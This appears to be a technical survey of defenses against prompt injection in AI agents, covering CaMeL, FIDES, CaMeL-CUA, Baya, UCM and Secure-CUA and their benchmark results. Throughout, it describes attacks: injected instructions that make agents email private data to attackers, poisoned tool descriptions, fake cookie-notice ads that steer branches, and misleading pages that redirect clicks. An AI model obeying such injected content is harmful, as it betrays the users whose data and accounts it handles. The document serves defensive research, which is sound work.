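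FIDES completed one benchmark task by accident. The user had asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transaction descriptions, so the planner had mostly amounts and dates to work from. It flagged a large payment as suspicious and changed the password. The change broke no rule, and the benchmark counted the task as complete.

In the attack tests, 152 injections succeeded against the basic agent, 21 against FIDES without policy checks, and none against FIDES with them. These counts exclude cases the team considered harmless or wrongly scored. AgentDojo's own count for FIDES with policy checks was 3. Some of the excluded cases were actions that the policies permitted, such as sending a Slack message without a link, so the zero means no attack violated the chosen policies.

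CaMeL's developers wrote that it "effectively solves the AgentDojo benchmark". In later tests, CaMeL still stopped the attacks but completed far fewer tasks than this claim suggests. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran the released code through an adapter, and none of 629 attacks succeeded. CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 attack-free tasks (29.9%), while the paper's own defense, also called SecureClaw, completed 59. *The LLMbda Calculus* reports that CaMeL completed 18 of 48 tasks (37.5%) with its policies on. The paper's own agent completed about twice as many, roughly the same as CaMeL without policies.

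These figures may be somewhat unfair to CaMeL, because both papers promote a rival system and an adapter can lower a score. Still, the second comparison suggests that the policies cause much of the loss. The rival agent lost many of the same tasks when the researchers removed its ability to grant programmed endorsements.

CaMeL also uses more computing than an undefended agent. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) measured 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens for the median AgentDojo task. FIDES can use far more tokens than CaMeL, because its planner rereads the history at every step. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted both designs to computer-use tasks. The two versions completed a similar share of the tasks, but the CaMeL version added 1.88 times the undefended agent's tokens, while the FIDES version added 29.6 times.

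AgentDojo's attack scores have become less informative as models have improved. *The Same Zero* (2026) ran four kinds of AgentDojo attack on the banking tasks against DeepSeek-chat with no defense, and only 4.3% succeeded. A simple filter that removes unneeded tools at the start of each task cut this to 0.0%, but it also cut the share of work the agent completed from 86.6% to 25.0%. The same type of filter had let 20 attacks through in the FIDES team's tests with GPT-4o. So a zero on this benchmark can come from a model that recognizes familiar attacks, or from an agent that can no longer do much. A better argument for CaMeL and FIDES than their benchmark scores is that their checks don't depend on the model recognizing attacks.

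### Untrusted text that arrives as an instruction

Those checks depend on the planner's instructions being trustworthy, an assumption that fails when one agent takes its instructions from another. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL with no data policies: a coordinator, a database agent and a notification agent. The user asked for a summary of all job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack, and the database contained an injected instruction.

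The database agent and the coordinator kept the text in variables and followed their programs. The coordinator's program inserted the summary into its request to the notification agent. That agent's planner treated the whole request as the user's words and wrote a program with an extra step that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. Each agent followed its own plan, but the user never asked for that email. The same thing happens when a coding agent presents a summary of old material as a user message.

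The fix is to send instructions and data through separate channels, with the labels attached to the data. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it on a version of AgentDojo with several agents. Attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected separately, and 0.0% with the new protocol. The worked example is better evidence for the flaw than the benchmark, because the last two figures are so close. The protocol reduced the number of completed tasks, though only modestly with the strongest models.

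Attackers can also exploit tool descriptions. CaMeL and FIDES both trust these descriptions, but an outsider may have written the tool. *ACE* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a taxi app whose description causes the planner to leave out a competing app. In ACE, the planner writes its program without seeing which apps the user has installed, using placeholders such as a document loader and a text summarizer. A second stage matches these placeholders to real apps. It judges each possible pair separately, so one app's description can't make another app less likely to be chosen.

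ACE then checks the information flows in the complete program before running it, as *SPA* does. ACE blocked every attack in InjecAgent, another prompt-injection benchmark. However, the planner has to guess what kinds of apps exist, so a good plan may have no matching apps.

When the planner cannot be changed, enforcement can go in a gateway between the existing agent and its tools. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) describes one such gateway, called SAMOS. SAMOS labels each tool instead of each piece of data. The label records whether the tool reads from confidential sources and whether it writes to confidential destinations. SAMOS also keeps one label for the whole session.

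Ntousakis applied SAMOS to a known attack on GitHub's tool server. In the attack, a stranger posts a report in a public code repository with instructions for the agent to collect information from the owner's private repositories and publish it. After the agent has read the report, SAMOS blocks it from opening a private repository.

This is easy to install but very coarse. A legitimate task may well need to compare a public bug report with private code. An ordinary confidentiality rule would allow the comparison and block only the later publication. No fixed label is correct for a tool that can read both public and private repositories, so its developer would have to split it in two or make it report a label with each result. The thesis tests SAMOS only on this case.

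### Products that enforce labels

Some companies now ship label checks, mostly as experiments. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that Agent Framework, the company's library for building agents, includes FIDES as an experimental feature. Developers state whether each tool accepts an untrusted context and how confidential that context may be. By default, the software hides untrusted results from the main model. If a call breaks a policy, the software blocks it or asks the user.

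The announcement and Microsoft's documentation give different defaults for tools that a developer forgets to label. Their output counts as trusted and public according to the announcement, but as untrusted and public according to the documentation. The documentation's default is much safer against injection, but neither default protects secrets, because customers' addresses returned by an unlabeled tool would count as public either way.

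Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes similar checks in GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal. Users have to turn the checks on with an experimental setting, and the checks cover only some of GitHub's tools. GitHub's tool server can now label its own results. It marks files and issues from public repositories as public and untrusted, and those from private repositories as private and trusted. Developers don't have to do any extra work, but if Bob pasted a customer's complaint into a private repository, the complaint would be labeled trusted.

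GitHub Agentic Workflows, which runs agents on repositories, filters content before the agent reads it. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes five levels of trust, based on who wrote an item and whether a project maintainer has accepted it. The developer sets a minimum level for each workflow. A gateway removes everything below that level and, according to GitHub, logs what it removed. A project can also let its maintainers raise the level of a single comment by giving it a thumbs-up.

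An agent that sorts bug reports from newcomers needs a low minimum, so it still reads much of what the filter could remove. GitHub Next also tracks secrecy labels, but when it described the system, it did not yet use them to block leaks. These products all label tool results, so none would help an agent that works from screenshots.

### Tasks that cannot be planned in advance

Better models and better policies can recover some of the tasks that these systems lose, but not all of them. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* calls a task data independent if one fixed sequence of tool calls and one final response solve it whatever the data contains. Let Solve(d) be the set of sequences that solve the task when the agent's data is d. The task is data independent if at least one sequence belongs to all of these sets:

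⋂ Solve(d) ≠ ∅, over all possible d

Copying a customer's review into a form passes this test if the sequence can refer to the review by a variable name. In AgentDojo, 5% of the workspace tasks and 10% of the travel tasks fail the test, compared with 43.8% of the banking tasks and 42.9% of the Slack tasks. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it.

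A task can fail the test and still be possible. When Bob's agent has to choose between the Refund and Close buttons, the right choice depends on the customer's message. CaMeL's planner can write both branches in advance, and FIDES's planner can request a yes-or-no answer. Both work because Bob's request already determines the possible actions.

If Bob instead tells the agent to "do whatever my supplier's email asks", the email might require a payment, a new password or a message to someone he has never mentioned. A program that covered every case would have to turn the email's sentences into tool calls, which would let the sender control the agent. CaMeL's planner can't write such a program without giving up control-flow integrity. FIDES's planner can open the email, but its context then becomes untrusted and the policy refuses the payment. A more capable planner would have the same problem,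 because the information it needs is only in the email. Bob has to read the email himself and either approve the actions or state them in his own words.

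## Can an agent plan its actions before it sees the screen?

CaMeL's planner can write a whole program in advance because each tool's behavior is known. A planner that has never seen the user's screen has no information about which page is open, where the Save button is, or whether a cookie notice covers it. Most computer-use agents therefore take a new screenshot before every action, and each screenshot gives strangers another chance to influence what the agent does next.

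Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) argue in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* that screens are more predictable than this suggests. Only a few situations are likely at each step, so a planner can write instructions for each of them without knowing which will occur. Their system, released in January 2026 and usually called CaMeL-CUA (for "computer-use agent"), applies CaMeL's design to screenshots and clicks.

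### A program made mostly of fallbacks

The planner receives the user's request and a list of functions, and writes one program before anything happens on the screen. When the program runs, a quarantined vision model reads the screenshots and returns descriptions or coordinates. The planner never sees these answers. Its instructions tell it to build the program from a repeated pattern called NOVA, for "Navigating via Observation, Verification, and Action":

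1. **Observe.** The program requests a description of the current screen.
2. **Verify.** A quarantined model compares the description with a condition that the planner wrote in advance, and returns OK, FAIL or UNKNOWN.
3. **Act.** The program follows the branch for that result, requests the coordinates of a button or field, and clicks or types.

If Bob asked the agent to save his changes to a product, part of the program might look like this in simplified form:

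```
seen = summarize_screenshot("Which page is open?")
check = verify_hypothesis(seen, "The product form is open")
if check == "OK":
    spot = find("the Save button of the product form")
    if spot is not None:
        click(spot)
else:
    ...  # steps for reaching the form from another page
```

Real programs are much longer. Foerster and colleagues compared them with the programs that CaMeL writes for AgentDojo's text tools, and with screen programs written without the NOVA instructions. These are averages per program:

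| | Text tools | Screen, without NOVA | Screen, with NOVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 71.6 | 213.3 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |
| Branches that depend on a quarantined model's answer | 1.9 | 7.9 | 24.2 |

About half of the steps in a NOVA program are fallbacks that don't execute in a given run. They take extra work to write, but the 24 branches in the last row matter more for security. Each branch is an implicit flow, because something on the screen affects which steps run. Under the usual rule for the program-counter label, every action inside such a branch would be untrusted, and a strict policy would refuse most of the program.

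Foerster and colleagues left out CaMeL's data policies because those policies need tools with a fixed meaning, and clicks don't have a fixed meaning. CaMeL-CUA keeps only control-flow integrity, so a stranger's text may still affect which of the planned steps run and what data they use.

The quarantined model can run on Bob's own computer, as it can in CaMeL. This keeps his screenshots away from the company that runs the planner. Foerster and colleagues ran UI-TARS, a small open vision model, locally.

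### What the OSWorld scores measure

The main tests used OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in ordinary programs such as Chrome, LibreOffice and the image editor GIMP. Automatic scoring works for 339 of them, and the benchmark counts the other 30 as successes by default.

Foerster and colleagues first ran three agents without any defense, allowing each 15 steps and one attempt per task. They then tested CaMeL-CUA on the tasks that each agent had solved, using that agent's model for vision. They report pass@k, the share of tasks solved in at least one of k independent attempts:

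| Tasks tested | Vision model | One attempt | Several attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 that UI-TARS had solved | UI-TARS | 41.7% | 65.0% (five) |
| 76 that OpenCUA had solved | OpenCUA | 28.9% | 63.2% (five) |
| 109 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 28.4% | 56.9% (five) |
| All 339 with automatic scoring | UI-TARS | 15.0% | 22.7% (three) |

The paper's claim that the design retains up to 57% of a frontier model's performance comes from the third row, with five attempts. With one attempt, the design retains 28%. The one-attempt figures probably exaggerate the loss somewhat, because the undefended agents score 100% on their own subsets by construction but might well fail some of those tasks on a second run.

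The five-attempt figures err in the other direction, because they assume something can recognize the successful attempt. That may be possible when the agent is looking for a setting in a menu, but it is a poor assumption when the agent is sending an email or paying an invoice, because a failed attempt may already have done harm.

The paper also reports that CaMeL-CUA improved the performance of small open models by up to 19%. That figure compares CaMeL-CUA's overall score of 29.0% with the 24.4% UI-TARS scored alone. Both scores include the 30 default successes. Without them, CaMeL-CUA solved 77 tasks in three attempts, and UI-TARS alone solved 60 in one. With one attempt, CaMeL-CUA solved 51, slightly fewer than the undefended UI-TARS, even though CaMeL-CUA had a much larger model as its planner.

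On the 60 UI-TARS tasks, CaMeL-CUA solved 35 in three attempts with the NOVA instructions and 11 without them. Replacing the vision model mattered much less. UI-TARS, OpenCUA and Claude each solved between 65% and 68% of those tasks after five attempts.

The choice of planner had a larger effect. Among nine planners tested on 17 tasks, GPT-5 solved 12 within five attempts and Grok-4 solved 10, while the others solved between four and six. GPT-5 solved three on its first attempt, fewer than Grok-4's five. But GPT-5 gained more from retries, whereas several other planners kept writing nearly the same program. These were 2025 models, and a stronger planner could probably anticipate more situations.

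On the same 17 tasks, CaMeL-CUA used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, and the FIDES version used 29.6 times as many. Model charges were $5.40 for CaMeL-CUA and $76.07 for the FIDES version, excluding the vision model, which ran locally.

The FIDES version also needed a weaker form of isolation. Its planner writes one step at a time, so it needed the yes-or-no results to choose the next one. Foerster and colleagues limited the information it could receive this way by capping each run at 70 function calls and 15 screen actions. The FIDES version solved 33.3% of the UI-TARS tasks in one attempt, fewer than CaMeL-CUA, and 66.7% in five, about the same as CaMeL-CUA.

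### Branch steering

An attacker who can't add steps to the program may still be able to choose which of its existing steps run. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. The attacker puts false visual evidence on the screen, the vision model reports it as real, and the program takes a harmful branch that the planner wrote for a legitimate purpose.

Attackers can easily exploit cookie notices. Many websites show one before anything else, so the planner usually includes steps to find it and click its button. In the tests, the agent clicked an advertisement that imitated a cookie notice, which took it to a website chosen by the attacker. The attack worked even though the agent took only steps in the program and the planner had not read the advertisement.

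Foerster and colleagues tried two cross-checks. In the first, a separate model compared the vision model's answer with the page's structure, the DOM. This can expose a standard image advertisement, which carries a marker in the DOM. But some other formats let the advertiser supply the code inside the frame, so the advertiser can make the DOM describe a cookie notice too. In the second, an independent vision model examined the screenshot and the original vision model's answer, but it had trouble distinguishing imitation notices from real ones.

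| Cross-check | Attack tested | Attacks flagged | Harmless Chrome tasks flagged within five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page structure | Image advertisement | 6 of 10 | 3 of 8 |
| Second vision model | Advertisement with its own code | 5 of 10 | 3 of 8 |

The samples are small, but the checks missed about half of the attacks and interrupted more than a third of ordinary browsing tasks, both poor results. The false alarms on Chrome tasks all came from real cookie notices that the checks misclassified as fake. Adding the second vision model raised total token use to 6.57 times that of the undefended agent.

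A subtler attack altered the pixels of a banner. The user wanted to browse natural products on a drug information site, but the vision model chose the link to one drug and justified the choice by describing the drug as a natural product. This explanation fitted the request, and neither cross-check caught the attack. The demonstration used one page and UI-TARS, a model whose internals anyone can study, so it doesn't show how often the attack would work against a closed model.

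The cross-checks can make a wrong answer less likely, but the answer remains untrusted because both models read evidence that the attacker may have supplied, and the join of two untrusted labels is untrusted.

Control-flow integrity limits the damage. Foerster and colleagues estimate that one false answer is enough to send the agent to the wrong website or make its task fail. To steal money, an attacker would need a program that already includes a payment, and would have to falsify at least two answers consistently, such as the locations of the recipient field and the confirmation button. They consider it structurally impossible for an attacker to add an action that is not already in the program.

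### When the program is right and the click is wrong

That last claim holds for the program's instructions, but not for their effects. CaMeL-CUA was the agent that downvoted a stranger's post when it should have upvoted another. Its program contained a call to find the upvote button and a click on whatever coordinates the call returned, but no instruction to downvote.

In Choudhary and colleagues' attack, misleading content on the page made the vision model return the coordinates of the other post's downvote button. The program checked only that it had received coordinates, so it continued along the correct branch and clicked. Unlike in branch steering, the attacker didn't change which branch ran. In the notation for one agent cycle, the semantic action aₜ was correct, but Ground(aₜ, oₜ) still depended on everything in the observation oₜ.

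Choudhary and colleagues compare this to an old attack on ordinary software. A program may call a function through a pointer, which holds the function's address. An attacker who overwrites the address can make the program run a different function without changing the instruction that calls it. Screen coordinates play the same role for a click as the address does for the call.

The four successes in five runs all came from one task, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 locating the buttons. That is too little evidence to estimate a general success rate, and newer models may be harder to mislead. But even one success shows that a fixed program does not guarantee fixed effects. It also weakens the argument that serious harm requires several coordinated false answers, since a single misplaced click could be enough if a dangerous button is on the same page.

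Choudhary and colleagues also tested CaMeL-CUA on 400 WebArena tasks without attacks, running each task five times with each of three models. It completed 13.17% of tasks, compared with 55.12% for an undefended agent. It used roughly 182,000 tokens per task, about half the undefended agent's 375,000, because it planned only once. It was still slower, taking about 408 seconds per task compared with 141.

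The comparison may be somewhat unfair to CaMeL-CUA. It comes from the developers of a rival system, which writes a new program for each action. CaMeL-CUA used GPT-5 as its planner throughout, while the undefended agent ran on newer models. CaMeL-CUA's NOVA instructions also came from studying successful plans on OSWorld, not WebArena. But even in its own developers' tests, its one-attempt score on all the scorable OSWorld tasks was only 15.0%. Both results suggest that a planner often fails to anticipate what will be on the screen.

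### Calling named operations instead of clicking

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm*, propose keeping the advance plan but replacing the clicks. Their paper first appeared in May with "Plan-Then-Execute" in its title. They want each website to have a typed interface, a list of named operations with documented inputs, outputs and effects. If Bob wanted to hide abusive reviews, the planner could write:

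```
for review in get_reviews(product="Blue bowl"):
    if ask_quarantined("Is this abusive?", review, YesNo):
        hide_review(review.id)
```

The code behind `hide_review` identifies the review by its number and makes the change through the shop's server, so no model has to find a Hide button. If the server offers no such operation, a developer can write a script that makes a fixed series of clicks in a browser. A reviewer may still fool the quarantined model into judging an abusive review harmless, but can't make the program delete a product or click a different button.

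The interface alone would not be enough, because an agent that reads the results of `get_reviews` before choosing its next operation can still obey an instruction in a review.

To estimate how many tasks suit this approach, Piet and colleagues classified 860 WebArena tasks by hand. They assumed that every site had a complete and trustworthy interface, and did not run an agent:

| What the task needs | Tasks |
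|---|---|
| A fixed program with no model at run time | 699 (81%) |
| A fixed program that uses a quarantined model to interpret text | 161 (19%) |
| New plans based on what the agent reads | 0 |

The zero partly reflects the benchmark, since WebArena's tasks are mostly self-contained requests, whereas AgentDojo's banking tasks often require an agent to follow instructions in a file. Even so, the classification suggests that CaMeL-CUA's low WebArena score has more to do with clicking blindly than with a need to replan.

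A complete interface is a demanding assumption. Postmill, the software behind WebArena's forum, offers only 16 operations to outside programs, enough for 33% of the forum's 129 tasks. GitLab offers hundreds, but some functions are available only on its web pages.

### Building the interface and testing it

Members of the same group then built such an agent, Baya, described in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). They wrote the interfaces for four WebArena sites by hand and tested Baya on 581 tasks with three models. Baya completed 77.8% of the tasks on average, compared with 55.1% for an agent that chose its actions step by step in a browser and 66.7% for a step-by-step agent that could use both the browser and Baya's interfaces.

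Most of Baya's lead over the agent with the same interfaces came from one site, the forum, where it was ahead by about 40 percentage points or more with every model. On the other three sites combined, Baya was ahead with Claude Sonnet 4.6 (81% against 64%), about level with Gemini 3.5 Flash, and behind with GPT-5.6 Luna (71% against 76%). Planning in advance therefore doesn't reliably improve an agent's work, though with a good interface it need not make it much worse either.

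Some tasks are harder through an API than on the web page. A customer can repeat an old order by clicking "Reorder", but a program using the API may have to look up the customer, find the order, create a cart, add the item, supply the addresses and submit the result, and each step can fail.

In the security tests, none of 84 attacks from the WASP benchmark influenced Baya's actions with any of the three models. On average, attacks influenced the step-by-step agent with the interfaces 16.2% of the time and the browser-only agent 25.5% of the time. These rates count any step toward the attacker's goal. Complete attacks were rare even without the defense, at most 5.6% for any combination of agent, model and site. Stronger evidence for Baya's security is that a model read website content while a program was running in only 11 of 627 programs (1.8%). Another 105 used simple text matching, which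 can't follow instructions.

Programs written in advance often fail when a site behaves unexpectedly. Piet and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for "furnture". A step-by-step agent would notice the empty results and correct the spelling, while a fixed program might report that no such items exist. Baya can rewrite a failed program up to three times. Its planner receives the old program and an error message such as "quantity is required", but no text from users of the site. An outsider's text can still make a program fail and trigger a rewrite, which is a small implicit flow, but the outsider can't write the error message that the planner receives.

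Baya has no labels and doesn't try to control explicit flows. Chow and colleagues exclude attacks that only change the outcome of a permitted task, such as a seller tricking the agent into buying a counterfeit. But typed interfaces would make labels possible again, because an operation like `hide_review` has the fixed meaning and separate arguments that CaMeL's policies need.

Each task cost about $0.70 and took 327 seconds with Baya, compared with $0.16 and 60 seconds for the browser-only agent. Reusing saved programs could reduce both for repeated tasks. These figures exclude the work of building the interfaces. Piet and colleagues call that work expensive but don't quantify it, and Chow and colleagues didn't measure it.

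Their account of the WebArena sites shows some of what the work involves. GitLab's published interface lists 1,028 operations but doesn't describe what they return. The shop's documentation lists product options as optional when adding an item to the cart, but the operation fails for clothes unless the program supplies a size and color. Developers have to discover such rules, fill in missing operations, and repair their scripts when the site changes.

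A language model could do some of this work, but it would have to explore live pages that contain strangers' text. An instruction on one of those pages might end up in the code for `get_reviews` and affect every later task that uses it. Piet and colleagues therefore want people or automated tools to check generated code before anyone trusts it, but they had not found a way to do this for large numbers of sites.

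It is also unclear which sites are worth the effort. *AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) recommends planning every step in advance for uniform sites, such as standard online shops, and planning one step at a time for changeable ones, including GitLab. But Baya did better on GitLab than on the shop with all three models, perhaps because a good set of operations matters more than how predictable the pages look.

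Piet and colleagues still prefer step-by-step agents for sites that change often, for open-ended exploration, and for tasks that span many sites without prepared interfaces. Desktop programs are also difficult because they may offer only their windows, which leaves the agent to work from the screen. Websites are easier because they already handle many user actions as requests to a server, and developers can turn those requests into named operations.

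## Can an agent work from a screen with the untrusted parts hidden?

Masking is a compromise between having the planner write its whole program in advance, which forces it to guess what will be on the screen, and showing it every full screenshot, which exposes it to whatever strangers have put there. The system covers the untrusted parts of the screen with placeholders and shows the planner the rest. On Bob's page, the planner would see the Title and Description fields, the Save button, and two blank boxes in place of the review and the advertisement. It can still choose each action after looking at a new screenshot, as an ordinary agent does.

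### Placeholders and typed questions

Nikolić and colleagues call their version untrusted content masking (UCM). A script in the browser finds every element with an untrusted label, hides its contents and draws a box in its place. The box shows an identifier, such as "review:2", so the planner can identify the kind of content underneath. The script also monitors the page for changes, because a comment may load after the rest of the page.

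Many tasks need nothing from under the boxes. When a task does, the planner sends a question to a quarantined model, which reads one hidden element and can't act. The planner has to name the element and choose the type of answer in advance:

| Type of answer | What the planner must specify |
|---|---|
| yes or no | nothing more |
| whole number or decimal | a minimum and a maximum |
| date | nothing more |
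| one option from a list | the options, at most ten |

The planner might ask a yes-or-no question, such as whether review 2 complains about the handle. Ordinary code checks that the answer has the right type and passes only the answer to the planner, without the quarantined model's reasoning. An instruction in the review may cause the quarantined model to answer wrongly, but a yes or no can't carry the instruction to the planner. The planner may ask at most five questions about each element during a task.

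Nikolić and colleagues built ten small websites, including a bank, a forum and a shop, and wrote ten tasks for each. Half the tasks required information that the boxes covered. In both halves, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 completed about as many tasks with masking as without it. Masking raised the median cost per task by a factor of 1.05 to 1.84, depending on the model and the kind of task. About 15% of tasks became cheaper. Nikolić and colleagues think this is because the boxes remove clutter, so that an agent uses a filter, for example, instead of scrolling through a long list.

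These sites had perfect labels, and the people who designed the defense also designed the tasks. GitLab was a more realistic test because it is a large application in everyday use, although Nikolić and colleagues still labeled it by hand. The masked agents solved most of the 41 kinds of GitLab task taken from WebArena. They gave up on four kinds, all of which required free text, such as the name or email address of a project's most active contributor. The planner can use a yes-or-no question to confirm a name it already has, but discovering a name this way isn't practical.

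The planner can declare such a task unsolvable and then request a text answer, which the user has to approve. With this fallback, the agents completed as many GitLab tasks as they did without masking. But approved text goes straight into the planner's context, so protection then depends on the user spotting any instruction in it.

In the GitLab tests, no attack succeeded when the pages were labeled correctly. Nikolić and colleagues strengthened the WASP attacks for these tests because recent models ignore the original versions. They changed the user's task so that the agent had to read the poisoned text, made the attacks less conspicuous, and had a model revise attacks that failed. They tested only 12 attacks, so the result is weak evidence by itself. The better argument for the defense is that the planner never receives the attacker's text when the labels are correct.

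### What the planner does with an answer

UCM restricts what the quarantined model can return, but not how the planner uses it. After a "yes", the planner chooses its next action based on the answer and everything else it has seen, and no rule set in advance limits which actions a "yes" can lead to. Seip and colleagues argue that even one bit can therefore steer the planner into a harmful branch.

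A wrong number can do more direct damage. In one of UCM's test tasks, the agent has to send $100 to a shop and find the shop's account number in past transactions, which count as untrusted. If the quarantined model returned an attacker's account number instead, the type check would accept it because it is also a valid whole number, and the planner could enter it in the payment form.

Seip and colleagues estimated the size of this gap with a modified version of their own masking system. They passed typed answers directly to the planner, as UCM does, and removed their checks on values and clicks. Attacks that presented a harmful action as a necessary step succeeded in 1.5% of tasks (about one in 65), and attacks that supplied a false value succeeded in 3.8% (about three in 78). The corresponding rates were 46.2% and 43.6% for an undefended agent with the same planner, which had three attempts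 at each task. The modified system was not UCM itself, and it ran each task only once, but the result suggests that hiding the text prevents most of these attacks and that the remaining risk comes through the answers.

### A small program for each action

Choudhary and colleagues keep the masks and also control what happens to the answers. In their system, Secure-CUA, released in October 2026, the planner writes a short program at every step. They call this program an action transaction, and it can produce only one action. The planner has to finish writing it before any model reads the hidden text. For Bob's task, it could be:

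```
review = query(7, "Return the exact review text.", str)
emit(Type("Description field", review))
```

The number 7 identifies the box that covers the review, and `str` requests free text. Secure-CUA then carries out the step as follows:

1. The runtime, the trusted software that connects the models to the browser, covers the review and the advertisement. It lists each box with its number, position and kind of content.
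2. The planner reads Bob's instruction, the history and the masked screen, and writes the program.
3. The runtime checks the program, which may use only a small part of Python. The questions and the description of the target must be fixed text, and the program can make at most 32 queries.
4. An interpreter runs the program. For the query, the runtime uncovers the review and sends it to a quarantined model together with the question, but without Bob's instruction. The runtime keeps the model's answer and gives the interpreter an opaque reference, a name that stands for the text without revealing it.
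5. A separate grounding model receives the operation, the words "Description field" and the masked screen. It returns coordinates, and the runtime checks that they fall on a field that accepts typing.
6. The runtime checks that the screen hasn't changed, clicks the field, and only then replaces the reference with the review's text.

Both attacks on the Title field now fail. The sentence in the review can't change the target, because the planner has already written "Description field". The advertisement can't mislead the grounding model, because that model is shown only a box. If a check fails before the click, the runtime does nothing in the browser, and the planner writes a new program from a fresh screenshot. The error message sent to the planner contains no text from the page.

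The program can also contain a decision. If Bob asks the agent to hide the review if it is abusive, the planner could write:

```
if query(7, "Is this review abusive?", bool):
    emit(Click("the Hide button"))
else:
    emit(Finish(answer="The review is not abusive"))
```

UCM's planner would receive the "yes" and choose the next action. In Secure-CUA, the interpreter receives it and follows the branch that the planner has already written. Free text can affect which branch runs only through a comparison with fixed text, such as a check on whether a reviewer's name is "Ann Lee".

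CaMeL-CUA also fixes its branches in advance, but it must do so for the whole task. Secure-CUA's planner only needs branches for what the hidden text might contain at the current step. If a cookie notice appears after the next click, the planner can handle it in the next program.

Some information about hidden content reaches the planner over time. The planner's history records which action ran, so a click on Hide reveals that the answer was "yes". A stranger who can influence the answers can therefore also affect later programs, but only through branches that earlier programs allowed. The boxes also reveal the approximate length of the hidden text, which a stranger chooses. A length seems unlikely to carry an instruction, but it means that the planner isn't completely isolated.

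### Generation integrity and grounding integrity

Choudhary and colleagues state this design's goal as two conditions, one for each half of the agent's cycle. They divide the observation oₜ into a trusted part, oₜᵀ, and an untrusted part, oₜᵁ. The superscript U means "untrusted" and is separate from U, the user's instruction.

Generation integrity concerns the choice of the semantic action. Let endₜ be the function that extracts permitted values from the untrusted part, and let actₜ be the function that turns those values into an action. The condition is:

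Generate(U, Hₜ, (oₜᵀ, oₜᵁ)) = actₜ(oₜᵀ, endₜ(oₜᵁ)), for every possible oₜᵁ

The agent must fix both functions from trusted information before it obtains any values. For Bob's original task, endₜ returns the review's text, v, and actₜ produces Type("Description field", v). The customer can change v by writing a different review but can't change the operation or the field.

Grounding integrity concerns the click. Let dₜ be the object that the semantic action describes, and let Target[ℓ] be the object that the input commands ℓ actually affect. The condition is:

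Target[Ground(aₜ, (oₜᵀ, oₜᵁ))] = Target[Ground(aₜ, oₜᵀ)] = dₜ, for every possible oₜᵁ

The first equality means that untrusted content can't move the click to a different object. The second means that the click lands on the right object, so it also rules out ordinary mistakes.

UCM limits endₜ through its answer types but puts no limit on actₜ, which is why it lacks generation integrity. The other designs have different gaps:

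| Design | Generation integrity | Grounding integrity |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL-CUA | yes, because the planner fixes the whole program in advance | no, because the vision model looks for buttons on the unmasked screen |
| Prismata | no, because the agent reads any untrusted content that the task needs | only partly, because it blocks forbidden controls but not a wrong choice among permitted ones |
| UCM | no, because the planner may use an answer in any way | yes, if the labels are correct and the model finds the right target |
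| Secure-CUA | yes, if the labels are correct | yes, under the same conditions as UCM |

Villa and colleagues partly accept the gap in Prismata. They don't try to stop attacks that stay within what the task permits, such as a fake review that persuades the agent to buy a particular product. They regard fake reviews as a problem that predates web agents and is for the site's moderators to handle. But an instruction hidden in a review could exploit the same gap.

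### The execution-integrity theorem

If both conditions hold at every step, it seems obvious that they hold for the whole run. Choudhary and colleagues prove this for an idealized agent with three properties:

- Its choice of action satisfies generation integrity in every state that the agent can reach.
- Its grounding step either satisfies grounding integrity or refuses to act.
- Its runtime controls all of the agent's contact with the application and executes only commands from the grounding step.

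An attacker A may change the untrusted content after every step, in response to what the agent has done. Let Runsₘ(A) be the set of all runs of up to m steps that can occur with this attacker, and let Perm be the set of runs in which every step satisfies both conditions. The theorem is:

Runsₘ(A) ⊆ Perm, for every permitted attacker A and every m

The proof is by induction on the number of steps. A run with no steps contains no violation. Suppose that the first t steps satisfy both conditions. The next step starts from a state that the agent can reach, so its semantic action satisfies generation integrity by the first property. The second property ensures that the commands either act on the intended object or never run, and the third ensures that nothing else reaches the application. The first t + 1 steps therefore satisfy both conditions. The proof also covers attackers who adapt, because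 the first two properties hold for all possible untrusted content.

Choudhary and colleagues also prove a partial converse. If a flaw in either half of the cycle lets an attacker force any possible outcome at each step, the attacker can chain these outcomes into any run that the application permits. The computation needed grows only polynomially with the length of the run's description. The proof assumes an attack that works every time and at every step, which is far more than their upvote attack demonstrated.

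The induction is sound but easy, because it already assumes security at each step. Showing that Secure-CUA has the three properties is harder. Choudhary and colleagues argue that it does, assuming that all content an attacker controls is labeled untrusted, the site's developer is honest, nobody has tampered with the browser or the agent, and the runtime and interpreter work as intended.

A further assumption is that the grounding model finds the right target. The runtime can check that a point lies on an editable field, but not that the field is Description rather than Title. That depends on the accuracy of a vision model. Strangers can't show this model any words or pictures, but they may be able to affect the size and arrangement of the boxes. The theorem doesn't cover how often that would cause a misplaced click.

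The theorem also covers only integrity. If the planner mistakenly wrote a program that copied a customer's address onto a public page, the run could still satisfy both conditions.

### The WebArena runs

Choudhary and colleagues tested Secure-CUA on the same 400 WebArena tasks as CaMeL-CUA, with 100 tasks from each of four sites (a forum, a shop, the shop's administration pages and GitLab). They ran every task five times with each of three models, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, for a total of 6,000 runs. Secure-CUA completed 53.55% of tasks on average, compared with 55.12% for the undefended agent.

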